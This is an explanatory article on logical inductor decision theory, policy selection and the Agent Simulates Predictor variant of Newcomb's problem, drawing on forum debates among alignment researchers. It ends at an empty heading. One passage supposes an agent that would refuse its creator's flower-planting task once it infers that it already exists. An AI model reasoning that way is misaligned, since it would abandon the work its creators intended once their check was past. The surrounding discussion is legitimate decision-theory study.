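# Logical inductor decision theory and the Agent Simulates Predictor problem

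## The problem and the agent

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a decision theory problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent chooses between taking an opaque box alone (one-boxing) and taking both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The predictor is far smarter than the agent in most versions of Newcomb's problem, but in ASP it is the weaker of the two. The agent has a copy of the predictor's program and enough computing time to run it to the end before choosing.

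Suppose the agent simulates the predictor. It then knows what is in the opaque box. If the box contains the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only the opaque box pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent two-boxes. The predictor cannot run the agent's whole computation, which is too long for it, but it can still predict this choice if it knows that the agent will work out the prediction and then do whatever pays best given that prediction. It therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that predictably one-boxes gets $1,000,000, so the ability to simulate the predictor leaves the first agent $999,000 worse off.

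Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, proposed the problem as a challenge to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had put forward in 2009 and which was meant to do well against predictors. Vladimir Slepnev wrote it up on the forum Less Wrong on 19 May 2011. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Slepnev with a related game that raises the same difficulty. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human, who has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable", since it seems wrong that better prediction should leave an agent worse off.

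### The proof-based version

The story with the boxes doesn't explain how a weak predictor can be confident about the result of a computation it has no time to run. Slepnev's formal version explains this by giving the predictor better axioms.

In this version the agent acts on proofs. It works in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is that". It tries the highest payoff first and works down, and it takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches for proofs about what the agent will do. It has much less time, but its theory is stronger and includes the assumption that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot establish even its own consistency, so this is a real advantage.)

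The predictor can now work out what the agent will do without tracing its long search. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it can prove what the opaque box contains. If the box is full, the agent will find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, the top of its list, and will two-box. If the box is empty, it will find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000. It can't first find a proof that some action pays more, because it would then take that action and not receive that amount. Peano arithmetic would have proved something false, which the predictor's axioms rule out. So the agent two-boxes in both cases, and since the predictor can prove this in a few lines, it leaves the box empty.

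The same kind of agent one-boxes and gets the million if it has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search, because it can then prove that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes. Cutting the agent's thinking short also helps. A comment beneath Abram Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) discusses an agent that stops its search long before the predictor's time runs out. This agent can reason that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof that it does, and the predictor will find that proof. It therefore one-boxes and gets the million. The commenter could not see how to build an agent that stops early in this problem but thinks longer in problems where that helps. Such an agent would have to stop early enough that the predictor could still prove what the agent does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes, and there is probably no such moment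 in a proof search.

### Logical inductors

Proofs are a narrow basis for decisions, since an agent cannot prove much of what it needs to know about its situation in the time it has. Ordinary probability theory is little help in guessing what the agent cannot prove. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as its premise, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must already be certain about the digit.

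Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, offered a way round this in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language corresponds to a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence φ after n steps of thinking, written P_n(φ), is the price of that share on day n. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover releases more and more proved sentences.

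The traders in this market are programs that read the day's prices and place orders to buy and sell. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the abridged version of the work, roughly defines a trader as exploiting the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A value or loss is possible if it results from some assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with what the prover has released so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits, where "efficient" means that the trader's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

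*Logical Induction* gives a construction that meets this condition. The construction goes through a list of all the efficient traders, merges more of them each day into a single large trader, and sets the day's prices so that this large trader has nothing to gain by trading.

One property of inductors that matters for ASP is that they learn patterns before they can prove the instances. If an efficient method could find a regularity that the prices didn't reflect, a trader could use it to make money forever, which the definition rules out. An inductor therefore eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if the digits are hard to predict. Similarly, if a program only produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns this well before it can run the program on every input.

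A logical inductor also learns to predict itself. Its formal language can express statements about programs, and the inductor is a program, so it assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it learns accurate beliefs about these prices while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. An agent that uses an inductor to choose is also a program. If such an agent starts to two-box regularly, the inductor learns this pattern as it would any other, and the price of "the agent two-boxes on problem n" rises towards $1.

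All of this holds in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their guarantees come "with poor convergence bounds", and there is almost no guarantee about the early stages. A trader can make only a finite profit from any finite run of unreasonable prices, so a market can have nonsensical prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor. Demski calls the danger of relying on such a young market "the madness of the early stages".

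Inductors also simplify ASP. In the proof-based version, the agent and the predictor differ in computing time and strength of axioms. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, points out that with inductors "the two dimensions collapse into one". An inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems, as it learns any other reliable pattern, so the predictor doesn't need special axioms. The two then differ only in the number of steps they run. The agent runs an inductor to stage n, and the predictor runs one to an earlier stage g(n). Because the guarantees concern the long run, there is one Newcomb problem for each n, and the question is what the agent settles into doing as n grows. Its utility on each problem is still only the money from that problem.

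The predictor might fill the box when the probability it assigns to one-boxing reaches a threshold such as 95%, or it might put in money in proportion to that probability. Although the predictor is weak, it eventually predicts the agent's action correctly every time if the agent settles on one of the two actions. If g(n) is small enough compared with n, the agent can compute exactly what the predictor will do.

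### Logical inductor decision theory

Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) is about the most direct way to turn an inductor into an agent. Researchers around MIRI discussed it from soon after the work on logical induction appeared, largely as a baseline for something better. On problem n, the agent runs its inductor to stage n. For each available action a, it then computes

E_n(U_n | A_n = a),

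where A_n is the action the agent takes, U_n is the utility it ends up with, and E_n is the expectation according to the prices P_n. In words, this is how much the agent expects to get, by its stage-n beliefs, on the supposition that it takes a. It takes the action with the highest figure. Demski's posts also call this agent LIEDT, with the extra E for "evidential", because evidential decision theory likewise judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it.

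As it stands, the recipe has a serious flaw. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows it with the 5-and-10 problem. The agent may take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. Ideally it would learn to take the $10, but there is a logical inductor with which it takes the $5 forever.

To get this result, Garrabrant supposes that a single trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it on conditional bets, which count only if their condition comes true. Some are bets that the agent gets 5 if it takes the $5, which is correct. The others are bets that it gets something worse if it takes the $10, which is false. No other trader is rich enough to move the prices much, so the agent believes both claims and takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void,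 and it does the same on the next problem. Requiring the market to always give the $10 some small probability would not help, because the false bets lose money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

The example is artificial because an agent allowed to prove things about its own payoffs can solve it by proof, as commenters acknowledge in the discussion below Garrabrant's post. It represents harder problems, where the agent can't find a proof and has to learn from experience what its actions lead to, but has no experience of actions it never takes.

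Exploration is the usual remedy. On rare occasions the agent takes an action whether or not it looks best, and it does so by a rule that its own inductor cannot foresee. LIDT gets its unpredictability from a self-referential sentence S_n, built to be true exactly when

P_n(S_n) < ε,

for some small number ε such as 0.01. If S_n is true, the agent explores. Suppose the market priced these sentences reliably below ε. They would then all be true, and a trader could buy them cheaply and collect $1 on each. If it priced them reliably above ε, they would all be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The price has to hover around ε, the agent explores on roughly that fraction of problems, and no efficient method can tell much better than that which problems they will be.

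With exploration, the false bets about the $10 eventually lose. The agent learns that the $10 pays 10 and takes it on all but a fraction of about ε of the problems. Garrabrant acknowledges that exploration has drawbacks. A disastrous action is still disastrous if the agent takes it only one time in a hundred. A more awkward problem is that the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because S_n came up true, and a predictor may well foresee the first and miss the second. When the payoff depends on a prediction, what the agent learns from exploring an action can therefore mislead it about what would happen if it took the same action routinely.

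### Updateful and updateless agents

An updateful agent chooses whichever action is best given everything it now knows. An updateless agent follows the policy, or rule from observations to actions, that looked best before it knew those things. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a blackmailer who can predict an AI system's behaviour from its source code. The blackmailer has a computer virus that will do $150 million of damage unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it, and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. An updateful agent would pay once the virus was released, because paying costs less than the damage. The blackmailer predicts this and releases the virus. An updateless agent has a policy of refusing, so the blackmailer doesn't release it.

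Here the agent has to set aside an observation. Logical updatelessness means doing the same with facts the agent learns by calculating. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that nobody knew how to make a logical inductor do this. His example again offers a choice of 5 or 10, but now the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the 10 when the bit is 1 and the 5 when it is 0. LIDT nearly always takes the 10. When the bit is 0, it has no reason to give up money for a case it knows is not actual, and when the bit is 1, it has no control over what it would have done if the bit were 0. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, where it can be worth some awkwardness to behave the same way whether or not you have anything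 to hide.

A Bayesian agent could deal with the bit by going back to its prior, the probabilities it held before it learned anything, and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, only earlier stages of its beliefs, and the earliest of these are unreasonable.

LIDT is updateful about both observations and computations. Its observations are added to the proved sentences, and the results of its computations are already reflected in the prices by stage n. The 2011 version of UDT did not update on observations but did update on the results of computation, which is why it fails on Drescher's problem. The prediction in ASP is the output of a program much shorter than the agent's deliberation, so by the time LIDT compares taking one box with taking two, it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled.

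## Repairs that make the agent predictable

LIDT takes both boxes in ASP because it chooses after it has worked out the prediction, when two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the box empty, so LIDT gets only $1,000. It fails in the same way on other problems, and people looking for a repair wanted one that would cover them all. One of these problems is counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, which is a mathematical fact that takes a lot of computation to determine. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a forum post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, describes a version that uses a distant binary digit of a constant such as π. Omega, a reliable predictor, computes the digit. If it is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid the $1 had the digit been 0. An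 agent that hasn't yet computed the digit thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, so it expects a policy of paying to earn 50 cents. Once it has computed that the digit is 0, paying only loses it $1. LIDT refuses to pay, and because Omega can foresee this, LIDT doesn't get the $2 when the digit is 1.

Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem is similar, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives another reason to worry about it. An agent that doesn't know the bit yet, but knows that it will take the 10 either way, might want to commit to taking the 5. In that case, it would prefer a different decision theory from its own. All of these agents would do better if they decided using their beliefs from before the calculation, which for an inductor means its beliefs at an earlier stage.

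### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Predictable Exploration* considers having the agent explore by a rule that others can foresee, since a predictor can miss ordinary exploration. This has two problems. If the agent's own inductor can also foresee the exploration, the agent already knows which action it will take when it compares its options, so its estimates for the other actions assume something it is sure is false. Also, an agent that openly tries cooperating encourages the other player to exploit it, so it probably learns to defect.

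For the first difficulty, Demski proposes exploring with an earlier stage of the inductor. That stage can't predict the exploration, so the agent's estimates are sound, but anyone who computes further can predict it. For the second difficulty, he proposes exploring policies instead of single actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, one such policy is cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the other player's. A player who can see this policy has some reason to cooperate, although Demski admits that LIDT would defect against it anyway.

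Stopping its thinking at the earlier stage would make the agent easier to predict but also less intelligent, so this repair isn't enough. Drescher described a variant of ASP in which stopping early doesn't help at all. The agent has to output a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes, and it gets nothing if the simulation is wrong. So it must do the long computation and find out what is in the box, and it needs some way to settle on one-boxing before then.

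*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted five weeks after the piece on exploration, offers a way to do this. A policy here is a program that takes the late prices P_n as its input and outputs an action. The agent first runs its inductor to a stage f(n) that is much smaller than n, for example log n. For each policy p on a list, it computes

E_f(n)(U_n | policy_n = p),

which is how much it expects to get, by its early beliefs, on the supposition that it adopts p. It adopts the policy with the highest figure, except on rare occasions when it explores by adopting one at random. Then it runs the inductor on to stage n, feeds P_n to the policy, and takes whatever action comes out.

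The agent can therefore still use its later thinking. One possible policy is LIDT itself, and the early stage can choose it where it does well. In Drescher's variant, the agent can adopt the policy of running the simulation, reporting the result and then taking one box whatever the result is.

Sentences that mention n may be too long for the market to trade at stage f(n), so Demski has the market estimate the utility of an unspecified problem among those it would be choosing a policy for. The list of policies also has to grow slowly for the early estimates to be reliable. If it grew fast, most of the policies on it could have badly wrong estimates, and an agent that always picks the highest estimate would tend to pick one that is too high. If it grows slowly enough, a trader can detect that the top-rated policies regularly do worse than estimated and bet against them, which lowers their prices.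 Demski thinks some rate of growth probably works but did not calculate one.

UDT2 was an earlier and vaguer proposal of this kind. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* describes an agent that rewrites itself as whichever program it expects to do best. Suppose two copies of such an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each get $10 if they choose different options. Both would turn into the program "choose A if your number is 1, otherwise choose B". The post also says that UDT2 solves Drescher's problem, but leaves out the details. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* whether policy selection gets anything right that UDT2 gets wrong. Demski didn't think so. He thought the two differed in that policy selection is precisely defined and is only mostly updateless, to a degree that depends on f.

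### Why it takes one box

Suppose that f(n) is well below g(n), the stage the predictor reaches. The predictor has time to simulate the agent's choice of policy, including any exploration. If the agent explores by adopting "always two-box", the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If it adopts "always one-box", the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. Adopting LIDT as the policy leads to two-boxing, which the predictor can also foresee. From these results, the market at stage f(n) learns that one-boxing policies pay far more, and the agent settles on such a policy. By stage n the agent knows that the box is full, but its policy still takes only that box.

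LIDT learns the opposite from its own exploration, because the predictor can't foresee it and the contents of the box don't change with it.

Policy selection will also exploit a lenient predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just over 95% and otherwise two-box, using randomness that the predictor can't foresee. The box is then always full, and the agent gets the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to the probability of one-boxing, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so it one-boxes every time.

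None of this works if g(n) is below f(n), because the early stage has already computed the prediction and the predictor can't see which policy the agent explores. When the agent tries a two-boxing policy, the box is as full as it would have been otherwise, so the agent gets $1,000 more. It learns to two-box, as LIDT does, and the predictor learns to leave the box empty.

The agent has to choose its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the choice, but late enough to know that the predictor is reliable. A comment in the *Predictable Exploration* thread argues that an inductor, unlike a proof search, quite likely has a period when both conditions hold, because it can learn to trust the predictor early on. Another comment gives a general reason for deciding early, which is that the agent can still choose to wait, whereas it can't go back if it decides late.

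### The choice of f

Policy selection includes no rule for finding this window. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute at stage f(n). A slower-growing f extends this to easier digits, and in ASP to weaker predictors, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. For example, if the market takes a million stages to produce good prices and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent doesn't choose policies with good prices until n reaches 2 to the power of a million, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

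Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and ASP problems at the very beginning and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise such problems. He also doubted that facts divide neatly into those to use and those to ignore. An agent that selects a policy doesn't need to divide them, because it decides in advance how to respond to each thing it might learn.

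In some problems, the agent may learn too much too early for any choice of f to work. Demski imagines an agent whose creator wanted flowers planted and ran the agent's code only after checking that it would plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. This is ASP with existence as the reward instead of the million dollars, and policy selection solves it if the agent doesn't yet know at stage f(n) that it exists. But it would be natural to give the inductor sense data or axioms about the agent from the start. The agent could then infer that it exists before choosing a policy, and it would see no reason to plant flowers.

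An agent that faces a series of decisions could choose a single policy for the whole series at stage f(n). It would then be unable to revise that policy, since the later and better-informed stages would only supply the policy's input.

Policy selection also seems to fail on the Troll Bridge problem, for any choice of f. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing, unless it crosses while exploring, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0, it would cross only when exploring, so crossing would indeed yield 0. The agent can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself, so the agent concludes that crossing yields 0 and stays put. As long as f keeps growing, the inductor eventually finds this argument by stage f(n). Christiano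 doubted the proof, and Demski, who had not checked it in detail, agreed that it needed more work.

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight, though he thought it solved more problems at once than any other trick then known. He ended the post by asking whether there was a principled way to choose f. In the comments, around 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, so that stage f(f(n)) would decide how to use stage f(n), which would decide how to use stage n. Martín Soto, another researcher, replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but leave more power with a very early stage that makes silly decisions. Soto thought the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent that has updated on too little has chaotic beliefs, and one that has updated on too much knows things it would be better off ignoring. To avoid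 both, the agent would already have to know which information to update on.

ASP supports Soto's view because, for any f that keeps growing, there is a predictor that stops before stage f(n) and still gets better with time, and the agent two-boxes against that predictor. Ngo's extra level would handle some of these predictors but not those that stop before f(f(n)). Some f could still work well on the problems an agent is likely to meet, and Demski replied to Ngo along these lines. He thought it better to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful might miss out on cooperating with similar reasoners elsewhere in a multiverse.

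*Doubts about Updatelessness* partly answers the question of what to update on. Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging can first look at a second bit, which matches the decisive one 75% of the time. It earns 50 cents on average if it always pays without looking, and 62.5 cents if it looks and pays only when the second bit is 1. Looking helps because Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it considers what the agent would have done had the decisive bit been different. If Omega changed the second bit too, the agent would do better to choose its policy without looking. The agent should therefore learn as much as it can about what the predictor holds fixed, and choose its policy before learning the rest. The post proves this for ordinary probabilities, but the proof doesn't quite carry over to logical inductors.

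### Putting strategies into a model

Asymptotic decision theory is a different repair that doesn't leave the decision to an early stage. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, posted in September 2018 by a researcher who uses the name Diffractor, describes an agent with a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. The agent sets aside any model that, on average, gives the wrong payoff for what the agent actually does. From the rest, it picks the model that gives the highest payoff to a good strategy, and plays that strategy. If the agent then gets less than the model predicted, that model is less likely to pass the check next time.

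In ASP, the true model uses the strategy to determine both the agent's choice and the prediction. It therefore returns $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box", so an agent that has learned to use this model one-boxes. The agent doesn't need to explore, because it can use the model to estimate what a strategy would earn without having tried it.

The agent still has to learn to use the right model, which may be difficult. Suppose its list also includes a model in which the box's contents stay as the predictor left them, whatever strategy the agent puts in. While the agent is one-boxing, this model gives the correct payoff, and it predicts $1,001,000 for two-boxing. An agent that favors the model with the highest predicted payoff would tend to use it. Diffractor describes a similar case in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the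 other to swerve. One model puts the agent's strategy into both drivers and the other puts it into only one. Both models pass the check, and the agent seems to end up choosing unpredictably between them and earning less than either predicted. Diffractor could not prove that the theory does well on all problems of a reasonable kind, and suspected that it doesn't.

The list of models also has to be finite. An infinite list could include, for every positive whole number n, a model in which a button gives electric shocks for the first n presses and a reward on every press after that. However many shocks the agent has had, one of these models predicts that the next press will give a reward, so the agent presses forever. The theory also treats each choice separately and does not naturally handle sequences of choices.

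Demski saw policy selection as a way to achieve the goal of asymptotic decision theory, using the early stage of the inductor as the model into which the agent puts its policies. Researchers had by then shelved asymptotic decision theory because they thought that two agents using it would crash into each other in the game of chicken. Diffractor found that this argument mistakenly treated an agent with one model as if it were the same as an agent with three.

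An agent that uses asymptotic decision theory does not pay in counterfactual mugging. This is a clear disadvantage compared with policy selection if paying is right, but *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether a logical coin makes for a fair problem. To predict what the agent would do if the digit were different, Omega has to imagine the agent's calculations coming out differently. An inductor's traders may compute the digit by standard algorithms, by random sampling or in encrypted form, and Omega can't change all of these results consistently without changing the rest of mathematics. Suppose the digit is really 1 and Omega changes only the calculations it can recognise. An agent whose traders compute the digit in some obscure way will still believe, in Omega's imagined case, that the digit is 1, so it will think the case isn't real, agree to pay and get the reward. An agent whose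 traders use the standard algorithms will believe the digit is 0, refuse to pay and get nothing.

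## Whether one-boxing is the right demand

Policy selection and asymptotic decision theory are both attempts to get the agent to take one box. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, was not convinced that a good agent has to do so. She and Demski argued about this at length in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019).

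Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent knows the predictor is reliable. Kosoy pointed out that a real agent would have to learn this, which normally takes repeated experience. She therefore considered an agent that faces the problem repeatedly and learns from its rewards. It gets more when it takes one box, so it comes to believe that taking one box causes the million to be in that box. Although this is physically false, the belief leads the agent to take one box and get the million.

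Whether the same happens in ASP depends on how the weak predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, it is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent knows that one-boxing for long enough will get the predictor to fill the box. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now but puts later millions at risk, so the agent settles on one-boxing. If the predictor only reads the agent's source code and ignores its choices, nothing the agent does in one round affects the box in later rounds, so the agent learns to two-box. Kosoy didn't count this as a failure, because she had never been convinced that the purely logical version of ASP was a fair problem.

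Kosoy had once joked about a "predictor" that consists of the single line "return DEFECT", with a note in the code explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Newcomb's problem is much like a prisoner's dilemma in which the predictor cooperates by filling the box. An agent has no reason to cooperate with this program, regardless of the note. The joke was half serious, because the program is the limiting case of a weak predictor, and Kosoy suspected that less extreme cases might be equally absurd tests. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about.

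*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls a problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. It would be unfair, for example, to punish an agent for being written in C++ rather than Python, or for the details of how it thinks. ASP is a borderline case. If one agent one-boxes immediately and another one-boxes after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, the predictor might fill the box for the first and not the second, although they behave identically.

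This difference matters less if the predictor is a logical inductor, which eventually predicts any agent that settles into a reliable pattern. In the long run, its predictions depend on what the agent does rather than how the agent reasons. That makes this version of ASP fairer than the one where the predictor is a program that can't learn, though it may not be fairer on any single early problem.

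### Demski's replies

Demski began with an agent that discounts the future steeply, or rarely meets the predictor, so that $1,000 now is worth more to it than $1 million at the next encounter. It two-boxes each time, but it would prefer to have been an agent that predictably one-boxes, and it would commit to one-boxing next time if it could. Kosoy replied that this agent should two-box, since it cares most about the present and two-boxing earns more now. She was also more interested in agents that discount very little, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

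Demski accepted her answer for a predictor whose first guess is fixed in advance, but he raised a harder case. Suppose the agent knows that this is the last such problem it will face. It has no later rounds to protect, so it two-boxes. Even a slow predictor can predict this and leave the box empty, so the agent loses the million. The loss can also spread to earlier rounds. If the agent is sure to two-box in the last round whatever happens, it gains nothing by one-boxing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

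The one-boxer does better in the same round, so impatience doesn't explain this loss. Demski imagined that the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before they start. A logical inductor acting as the predictor can then learn from very similar cases and probably be right the first time.

Kosoy objected that an agent with much more computing power could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor can't be relied on. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor predicts first rounds correctly. If it learned this by meeting many predictors in turn, it would again learn that one-boxing leads them to fill the box.

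Demski next replied that deliberation takes time. LIDT decides at the end of its deliberation, but an agent could decide near the start and keep refining its probabilities afterwards. A much slower predictor could still predict that early decision.

The agent would need some way to learn that deciding early is a good idea. Demski suggested that it spend the first part of its thinking time practising on randomly chosen smaller problems in which it also has the source code of everything involved. It would treat each problem separately and try only to get the best score on that one. It could still learn to decide early when being predictable helps. This doesn't rely on the agent caring about later rounds, so it also works for a last encounter. Demski admitted that the agent might learn this too late, in which case two-boxing is probably the best it can do.

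### Avoiding expensive computations

Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and showed how an agent of the kind she studied could do it. Her agent can choose which programs to run while it thinks. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, including any random bits it will use, and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds as long as the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough compute to run. If the agent runs a program that needs more, the predictor might defect.

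Kosoy's agents learn partial hypotheses, which describe some regularity and leave the rest open, and they judge each hypothesis by the payoff it guarantees. In this game the agent can learn that if it avoids expensive programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. This hypothesis guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is the best available if the predictor can't be exploited. The agent may also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its own state, which corresponds to simulating the predictor in ASP. But that hypothesis doesn't predict what state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection and doesn't change what the agent does.

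The agent therefore wins by not doing some calculations. In Drescher's variant, the agent has to hand over a correct simulation of the predictor, so this wouldn't help unless the predictor could also recognise a decision the agent made before the simulation started.

By the end, Kosoy and Demski agreed that a theory of decisions has to include an account of how the agent learns. Demski was willing to stop requiring agents to solve the purely logical problems and to use versions that an agent can learn from, although he thought the close analogy between the two kinds deserved attention. They took a similar view of counterfactual mugging. An agent could not learn from experience that Omega's payment depends on what it would have done in a situation that didn't arise, so Kosoy did not think every sophisticated agent must pay. But if the agent can make commitments that Omega sees, it can learn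 which ones are rewarded.

Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments early and be stuck with them, and Kosoy replied that commitments should expire. Demski accepted that this would usually work but wanted a principle for setting the time limit. He saw the same difficulty in choosing f for policy selection.

### Do reinforcement learners take one box?

Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns by trial and error from rewards, will end up one-boxing if it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. The result covers value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and eventually choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate,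 the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent is following that policy.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. The probability that the opaque box is full equals p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. Suppose the agent one-boxes 99% of the time and explores two-boxing the rest of the time. The box is full 99% of the time whichever action it takes, so one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing averages 14.9. Two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing whatever the agent's current policy, so the only policy it can settle on is to two-box every time, which earns 5 per round. The agent's average reward is 5 + 5p, so an agent that always one-boxed would get 10.

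The results differ because they assume different predictors. Bell and colleagues' predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, so the box's contents don't change when the agent happens to explore, whereas Kosoy had in mind a predictor that foresees the action itself. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor foresees the action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor misses, this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With an accuracy of 90%, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 6, and a standard learner learns this by trying both.

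Kosoy noted this distinction in her exchange with Demski, where she said that a perfect predictor needs either an agent that doesn't randomise or access to the agent's random bits. She thought a predictor that responds to probabilities was a harder case, because the agent would struggle to learn from experience that the predictor worked that way. She thought one of her partial hypotheses could describe such a predictor, but that the hypothesis would be complex and difficult to learn. Her claim about "any" reinforcement learner is therefore too strong, though it holds for the kind of predictor she mostly discussed.

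Her example of a predictor that learns from past choices works only if the agent cares about later rounds. The current choice comes too late to affect the current box, so a learner that looked only at the immediate reward would two-box. Bell and colleagues' Newcomb learner is one example, since its version of the problem has no later rounds for a choice to affect.

ASP is closer to Bell and colleagues' problem, because in both the box doesn't change when the agent explores. Bell and colleagues think their version is the more realistic one for AI, because a program can act in a practically random way while others work out its probabilities from its code.

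A learner can escape the result in two ways. If it stops exploring while it is one-boxing, it can go on one-boxing forever, because it never finds out that two-boxing would have paid more. This depends on luck or on stopping at the right time. It can also estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to choose the best policy among those they consider. Demski's policy selection also relies on evaluating whole policies.

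### Rounds that happen only in thought

Kosoy's agent learns over many actual rounds, but the agent in ASP may meet the predictor only once. Demski answers this with the idea of logical time. *Logical Time*, an earlier forum post of his, describes a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines how the game would continue, sees that it ends in defeat and makes a different move. The imagined game never takes place, but the real move depends on its result. In this sense the imagined game comes before the real move in logical time.

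An agent facing a new decision can forecast the outcome from similar problems that are small enough to work through, including the same problem with less thinking time for every agent. These smaller problems serve as earlier rounds, which is why Demski says that in logical time all games are iterated games. Two agents who understand this could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by treating smaller versions of the game as previous rounds and playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move.

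LIDT learns from smaller problems but considers only the payoff of the current decision. Demski notes that this lowers its payoff even for that decision. In ASP, the predictor learns from LIDT's two-boxing on the smaller problems to leave the box empty on the larger one.

Unfortunately, almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one in which both players defect nearly all the time. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. An agent that treats its decisions as rounds of a longer game makes cooperation possible, but nothing guarantees that the players will cooperate.

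### The race to decide first

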